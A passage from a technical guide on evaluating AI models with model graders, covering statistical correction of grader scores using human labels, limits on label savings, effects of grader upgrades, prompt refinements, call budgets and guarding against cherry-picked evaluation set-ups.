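With $\lambda$ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with $\lambda$ = 1 it is plain PPI. The best value depends on how informative the grader is, and is about 0.6 in the running example. Suppose people had found 24 harmful replies in the sample and the grader had flagged 30. The grader flags only 26% of the full set, so the sample probably contains too many harmful replies by chance. The estimate is then 24 + 0.6 × (26 − 30) = 21.6%.

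| Method, with 100 labels and 1,000 graded replies | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | ±8.1 points |
| Human labels alone | ±7.8 points |
| PPI | ±6.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The graders, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, were weak, with a $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. With 41 to 49 human votes per pair of models, the error-rate correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, almost the whole range, while PPI++ gave intervals of 27 to 30 points. By the usual formula, the human votes alone would have given intervals of 23 to 26 points, so graders this weak apparently added nothing.

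PPI needs a labelled sample representative of the replies being scored. If the evaluator picks 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies, the grader in the running example flags 45 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones. That total matches the true count of 50, so the grader seems to have no bias and PPI leaves the reported 26% unchanged. The error-rate correction still gives 20%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix. This is why Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction when the labelled sample comes from an older or differently composed dataset.

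### A limit on the savings

When people label a random sample, the most that a grader can save depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its verdicts and the true labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number. In the running example $\rho^2$ is 0.53, so 100 labels can do the work of at most 214.

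They then proved that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 when the grader is no better at its task than the evaluated model is at its own. In that case the grader can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The proof has four conditions:

- The grader agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives a correct (or safe) reply.
- The method is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average.
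- People label a random sample of the evaluated model's own replies.
- Both the true labels and the grader's verdicts are yes or no. If the grader gives probabilities instead, a similar limit holds for PPI++.

A good model is hard to grade. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 questions right and the grader makes ten mistakes. Even if the grader catches all ten wrong answers, it also rejects ten right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. In this case, using human labels to correct the grader's scores gives an estimate at most as precise as 1.8 times as many human labels would give alone.

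The grader in the running example is right 90% of the time and the chatbot is safe 80% of the time, so the limit of two doesn't apply. If the chatbot improves to 95% safe, the limit applies, and 100 human labels combined with the same grader's scores are worth at most 134 human labels alone.

A more accurate grader raises the limit. If it makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, a set of human labels can be as useful as a set up to four times as large. A grader can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, for instance when it has a reference answer.

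In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the best possible factor stayed below two except when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was often well below two, even when the grader was somewhat better than the evaluated model. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor, but it was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

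### Reusing labels from other models

The limit applies to labels for the evaluated model's own replies. An evaluator who assumes a grader's error rates are the same for every model can reuse labels from earlier models and may need no new ones.

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, used human labels to correct model graders' scores for feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback and graded one another's, and people labelled the feedback from six of them. Most graders accepted over 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. This gives a $J$ of about 0.2, so correcting any one grader's total would be unstable.

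Voting had limited benefit because all 14 graders missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments. A majority vote rejected 19% of the invalid comments. Rejecting a comment whenever four graders objected raised this to 31%, and the estimated share of valid comments was then off by at most 2.8 percentage points for each of the six models.

Jain and colleagues then applied the relation between true and reported rates to every combination of model and grader. They used the 196 reported rates to estimate 42 unknowns: the true rate for each of the 14 models, and the sensitivity and specificity of each of the 14 graders. Without human labels, the estimates reproduced the graders' leniency, with errors of up to 15.8 points. Penalizing departures from the known results of the labelled models corrected much of this. One labelled model was enough to match the best voting rule, and five reduced the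 error to 1.2 points.

They describe this as twice as good as voting, but the comparison is uneven because it sets an average error against a maximum. The 1.2 points is the average error over six tests, each with five labelled models and one left to test, while the 2.8 points is the largest error among six models. The models were also very similar. People judged between 92.8% and 95.4% of the comments valid for five of them, and 86.5% for the sixth. Guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points on average. The regression does better than that guess, but six similar models are a weak test of whether error rates stay the same from one model to the next.

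### When a new model makes different mistakes

Suppose a new chatbot's harmful replies are subtler, so the grader catches 60% of them instead of 90%. Its specificity is still 0.9. If 30% of the new chatbot's replies are harmful, the grader flags 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%. The correction with the old error rates gives

$$\frac{0.25 + 0.9 - 1}{0.8} \approx 0.19$$

The new chatbot appears slightly safer than the old one, but its true rate of harmful replies is 30%, compared with 20% for the old one.

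Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, the grader, had a $J$ of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
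| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error-rate correction, same rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Sharing the error rates strengthened the wrong conclusion. PPI++ identified the right winner but overestimated its lead, and the method's interval did not contain the true value.

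Fiedler recommends labelling some replies from each model, calculating $J$ for each, and reporting the difference with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the correction shouldn't use the same grader error rates for both models. If it includes zero, sharing them may still be unsafe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero. The two models were only 0.3 points apart, but the correction with shared error rates put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded a tie.

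In the chatbot example, a random sample of 100 new replies would contain about 30 harmful ones. The grader would catch about 18 of them instead of the expected 27, a gap too large to be chance. The evaluator could then use the new labels for PPI++, which doesn't need the old error rates. The corrected rate can also come out negative, which is impossible for a true rate. This happens if, for example, the grader flags only 7% of replies when false alarms alone should account for 10%. On a large set of replies, a negative rate probably means the assumed specificity is wrong.

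The error rates sometimes depend on a feature the evaluator can measure, such as length. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating these rates separately for short and long replies, correcting each group's score and then averaging. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also has a version that allows error rates to differ between groups of outputs.

### When the labellers are wrong or disagree

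The correction assumes the human labels are correct, so it reproduces the labellers' mistakes. Suppose the labellers mislabel 5% of the 200 harmful replies and 5% of the 800 harmless ones, independently of the grader. They would call 190 + 40 = 230 of the 1,000 replies harmful. Measured against their labels, the grader's sensitivity would appear to be 0.76 and its specificity 0.89, and the corrected rate would be 23%, which matches the labellers' rate instead of the true 20%.

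If the evaluator knows the labellers' error rates, the same formula can correct their total: (0.23 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.9 = 0.20. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity also requires the grader's errors to be independent of the labellers'. This independence is doubtful if both misjudge the same subtle replies.

People can also disagree about what counts as good. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one grader, Qwen2.5 32B, with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 SummEval summaries. Across the four criteria, the grader's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average rating of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with that of five crowdworkers. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the grader's scores did. Correcting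 the grader's scores with the crowdworkers' labels would give a very different result from correcting them with the experts' labels.

Checking agreement within each group of labellers would not have revealed the problem, because each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The groups differed in how well their ratings distinguished the 16 systems that wrote the summaries. Differences between systems explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', which is what chance would produce. The cause is unclear, partly because the two groups followed different procedures. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated in a single anonymous round.

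An evaluator can run the same check on the labelled sample, though ratings will also fail to separate systems that are equally good. A more direct test is to have two people from different groups label the same replies, then calculate a corrected score from each person's labels. If the two scores differ by more than chance explains, the labellers need to agree on a standard, or the evaluator should report both scores and say whose labels produced each.

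## Choosing a combination and keeping it sound

Besides correcting a final score with human labels, an evaluator can try several combinations of refinements on the labelled items and see which one agrees best with people. Soumik did this between April and June 2025 with nine strategies and five graders. The graders compared 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar, an adversarial set in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Soumik also used 375 constructed pairs to measure individual biases.

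Soumik prints the main results for five of the nine strategies: a plain prompt, an order swap that records disagreements as ties, a generic rubric with five criteria such as accuracy and clarity, step-by-step reasoning, and all three refinements together. The table gives the share of MT-Bench verdicts (A, B or tie) that matched the human label:

| Grader | Plain prompt | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | All three |
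|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The full combination raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It helped most where the plain prompt had done worst. The rubric alone changed agreement by −1 to +2 points, perhaps because it used the same five criteria for every question and included no information about the right answer. With 400 pairs, Soumik could reliably detect only improvements of 4 to 5 points or more, so most of the smaller differences in the table may be chance. The gains from the full combination for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash are clear even after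 correcting for the number of comparisons.

### How the refinements interact

On LLMBar, the order swap lowered agreement for every grader:

| Grader | Plain prompt | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | 71.9% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
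| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | 82.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The loss was between 1.5 and 11.1 points. (Soumik's text gives 3 to 13, which doesn't match the table.) It arises because a disagreement between the two calls counts as a tie. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong, and a swapped pair counts as correct only if both calls pick the better answer. Apart from random noise, both calls can't pick it more often than a single call does. On MT-Bench, by contrast, 24% of the human labels are ties, while four of the five graders called ties on only 3% to 4% of pairs under the plain prompt. Swapping gave them more ties, some of which matched the human labels.

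Soumik advises against order swaps on adversarial sets. That advice seems too broad, because the loss comes from scoring a tie as a mistake. An evaluator who counts a tie as half a win, or sends disagreements to a person, doesn't take the same loss.

On constructed pairs of equal quality, the preference for markdown ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on a scale from −1 to 1, and the preference for length ranged from −0.12 for Claude to +0.44 for Llama. Position bias was at most 0.04, but that figure comes from pairs of identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. Order still mattered when the answers differed, as swapping it raised the share of ties on MT-Bench by 8 to 17 points.

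A combination of refinements can improve agreement while worsening a bias. Using all three together raised the preference for length in four of the five graders, including Claude, whose preference went from −0.12 to +0.14. An evaluator who adopted the combination for its 11.5-point gain in agreement would need to correct for length when comparing a wordy model with a terse one, which might not have been necessary with the plain prompt.

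The refinements don't seem to strengthen or weaken one another much. For Claude on MT-Bench, swapping added 0.8 points, the rubric 2.0 and reasoning 7.2, for a total of 10.0. Using all three together added 11.5. For the other four graders, the sum is within 2 points of the combined effect, and on LLMBar it is within 5 points for all five. Gaps of that size could be due to chance. The choice of grader and whether the pairs include real ties matter far more.

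Soumik ends by recommending strategies for each model, but all five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the recommendations are of little use for current graders. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 71.0% is also the highest of many results, and the highest result is usually due partly to luck.

### What each refinement costs

The cost depends on whether the evaluator needs a total or individual verdicts. For a total, the evaluator can vary the order, the wording and the grader from one item to the next. This takes no extra calls, and the errors partly cancel across items. A reliable verdict on a single item needs several calls on that item. The table gives the calls per item in brackets:

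| Diagnosed error | For a total or ranking | For individual verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Grade more items once each (1) | Repeat and take the majority (3 to 11) |
| Order of answers | Pick the order at random (1) | Grade in both orders (2 or more) |
| Order of score options | Pick the order at random (1) | Average over random orders (3 to 5) |
| Wording | Spread several wordings over the items (1) | Average over several wordings (about 5) |
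| Vague standard | Rewrite the rubric (1) | Rewrite it and grade each criterion separately (1 per criterion) |
| Length and formatting | Strip the formatting or adjust the total (1) | Strip the formatting (1) |
| Leniency that differs between graders | Rotate the graders (1) | Have every grader score the item (1 per grader) |
| Mistakes on different items | Correct with human labels (1, plus labels) | Use two graders and a third for disagreements (just over 2) |
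| Mistakes that graders share | Correct with human labels (1, plus labels) | Have a person review the item |

Repeated grading calls help most on close items. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts in both orders, then reran everything unchanged. The outcome changed on 43% of the prompts that another run had scored as an exact tie, but on only about 5% of those where the grader strongly preferred one answer. An evaluator can therefore grade every item once and repeat only the close ones.

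### A procedure for a fixed budget

1. Decide whether the evaluation needs a total, a ranking or individual verdicts.
2. Spend a small part of the budget on the diagnostic tests, using items from the real task and some human labels.
3. Make the changes that need no extra calls, such as random order, plain text and repairs to the rubric lines behind most of the errors.
4. Spend the remaining calls on the largest error left. If the available graders all share it, pay for human labels instead of calls.
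5. Compare the result with a single plain call on labelled items that played no part in the choice, and keep the plain call if the refinements make no clear difference.

### Two close models

Suppose models X and Y are close, and X gives the better answer to 55% of questions. The evaluator has 1,200 calls and spends 200 on a pilot, grading 50 pairs twice in each order. Reruns rarely change the verdict, but the order does on 44% of pairs. This matches the earlier example of a grader that is right 80% of the time in one order and 60% in the other. Since noise is low, repeating calls in the same order would be a waste. The evaluator could spend the other 1,000 calls in these ways:

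| Option | Questions | Calls per question | Standard error of X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, random order | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |
| Both orders, disagreement is a tie | 500 | 2 | 1.7 points |
| Three graders, random order | 333 | 3 | 1.8 points |
| Five wordings, random order | 200 | 5 | 2.0 points |

The calculation assumes that all the graders are equally accurate and that extra calls err independently, which makes the last two rows look better than they should. The single call still has the smallest standard error. If only 500 questions exist, grading in the second order is a sensible use of the spare calls.

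None of these options settles the question. Because of the grader's mistakes, X's expected win rate is only 52%, and the evaluator would need about 4,900 questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant lead. If the grader were right 90% of the time in either order, X's expected win rate would be 54%, and the evaluator would need about 1,200 questions. When models are close, a rubric or grader that raises accuracy helps much more than repetition.

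Grading many questions with one model and one prompt also gives false confidence. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing graded 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches with three graders and five prompt wordings. At 2,000 matches, the usual 95% interval from a single grader and wording contained the average of all 15 combinations only 78% of the time, and this share fell as matches were added. Dividing the questions among several graders and wordings reduces this problem without extra calls. It's best to give each grader an equal share, as Zhu and colleagues do in their rotation scheme.

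### The share of harmful replies

In the running example, 200 of 1,000 replies are harmful and the grader flags 260. Suppose reruns give nearly the same verdicts and a labelled sample shows that the grader flags 10% of harmless replies. The error is then systematic. The table assumes that the mistakes of any two graders have a correlation of 0.4, and that the 100 or 120 labelled replies in the last three rows are additional to the 1,000:

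| Option | Grader calls | Human labels | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 1,000 | 0 | 26% |
| Same grader three times, majority | 3,000 | 0 | 26% |
| Two graders, flag only if both flag | 2,000 | 0 | 21% |
| Two graders, third decides | 2,108 | 0 | 23% |
| Two graders, person decides | 2,000 | 108 | 23% |
| One grader, PPI++ | 1,100 | 100 | 20% ± 5.6 |
| Two graders averaged, PPI++ | 2,200 | 100 | 20% ± 5.2 |
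| One grader, PPI++ | 1,120 | 120 | 20% ± 5.2 |

As before, requiring both graders to flag a reply comes close to the truth only by luck, which PPI++ doesn't depend on. The last two rows have the same margin, so adding 1,080 grader calls has the same effect on it as adding 20 human labels. A second grader is therefore worth adding only if a human label costs more than about 54 grader calls.

If the evaluator wants to block harmful replies and not just count them, correcting the total doesn't help, and it makes more sense to send disagreements to a person.

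Adding more wordings would probably help little in this case. On 141 replies from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing attributes 43.8% of the variance in the average score to the choice of grader and less than 0.5% to the wording alone. Using three graders with three wordings each cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many calls. A design with 120 times as many calls cut it by only 5% more. These figures measure how precise the average score is and don't show whether it is accurate.

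### When the grader changes

Developers replace and withdraw models, so a set-up that passed its checks may not last. A newer or larger replacement isn't necessarily a better grader. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 as graders, comparing each with the next size or release on three sets of answer pairs. Only Qwen3's step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters brought a robust gain, on LLMBar (from 46.3% to 61.7%) and on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes. No MiniMax release was clearly better than the one before, and no grader was best on every dataset.

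An upgrade can still change verdicts even when accuracy stays the same. When Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the total moved by only 0.18 points on a 100-point scale, but the outcome changed on 38.3% of prompts, 19 percentage points more than on a rerun of GPT-4.1. Leniency can also shift. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers as correct or incorrect. Design choices rarely affected accuracy, but switching graders moved leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a more detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9.

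Sunkavalli compared five older graders with their successors on the same 977 essays, and the average score shifted every time. The largest shift was a drop of 133 points out of 1,000, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. A school that made that switch between two years would have seen scores fall steeply even if its pupils wrote just as well as before. The correlation with human marks hardly changed (0.51 before, 0.53 after), so checking only the correlation would have missed the drop.

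A small check set is often enough to catch such shifts. Regrading 20 fixed essays with both versions would detect four of Sunkavalli's five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, needed about 100. Recalibrating the new version on 100 human-marked essays removed the 133-point drop on average, though any one calibration could be off by up to about 13 points.

The evaluator should run this comparison while both versions are still available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through the study, and Ayyagari lost access to an older Gemini model in the same way. Human labels remain usable after the grader becomes unavailable, because they describe the replies. In the running example, the evaluator needs only 100 calls to measure a new grader's error rates on the replies people have already labelled.

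### What to fix and what to log

Usami and colleagues define a grader as the combination of the exact model version, the prompt template, the rubric, settings such as temperature, the program that extracts the verdict, and the system that runs the model. Changing any of these makes a new grader, and the evaluator should repeat the checks. Keeping them all fixed doesn't guarantee identical verdicts, as Ayyagari's reruns at temperature zero showed, so the records should also include a flip rate.

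Changing one thing at a time also helps. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) regraded 40 chat-based exams with a model from a different developer and matched only 35% of the original grades. Regrading the exams with the original model showed that the mismatch came from the procedure rather than the new model. The original grader had built up its grade turn by turn, while the new one read the whole transcript at once.

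Parsing failures should be logged separately. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, the software couldn't extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies. Ayyagari then switched to a fixed output format that allowed only A, B or tie. Yang and colleagues ran debates between pairs of graders in which their program recorded an unreadable first verdict as "A". On a balanced set, "A" is right about half the time, so an unreadable reply looks like an ordinary guess. Debating with a much stronger grader seemed to raise Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy by about 30 points. Nobody can tell how much of that came from the debate, because the program saved neither the raw replies nor a record of which ones it had failed to read, though both would have been easy to store.

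### Choosing the combination that gives the preferred result

With so many defensible set-ups, an evaluator can usually find one that gives the answer they want. With two graders, the choice of voting rule alone can double the reported rate of harmful replies, and a developer would naturally find reasons to prefer the rule that gives the lower rate. The choice of grader can also change the results. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results of the form "model A beats model B". Twelve held in every rerun of the main grader, but only eight held with every grader that assessed them.

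Picking the combination with the highest score inflates that score, even when nobody intends to cheat. If ten combinations differ only by random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.1 points too high on average. Messing estimates the effect for a developer who enters 27 equally good variants of a model on a leaderboard and publishes only the best score. (An earlier study found 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before the model's launch.) With one grader and one wording, the expected gain is 56 points on the Elo scale, which Arena used for its ratings. Averaging over three graders and five wordings reduces the gain to 32 points.

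Choosing the combination that agrees best with human labels is legitimate if the evaluator then measures its agreement on fresh labels, but choosing after seeing which model wins is not. Yorke recommends picking a few plausible set-ups in advance and reporting all their results, along with an unchanged rerun of each. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes the stricter safeguard of committing to a set-up before the model that will run it is released, so that researchers have no results to tune it to.
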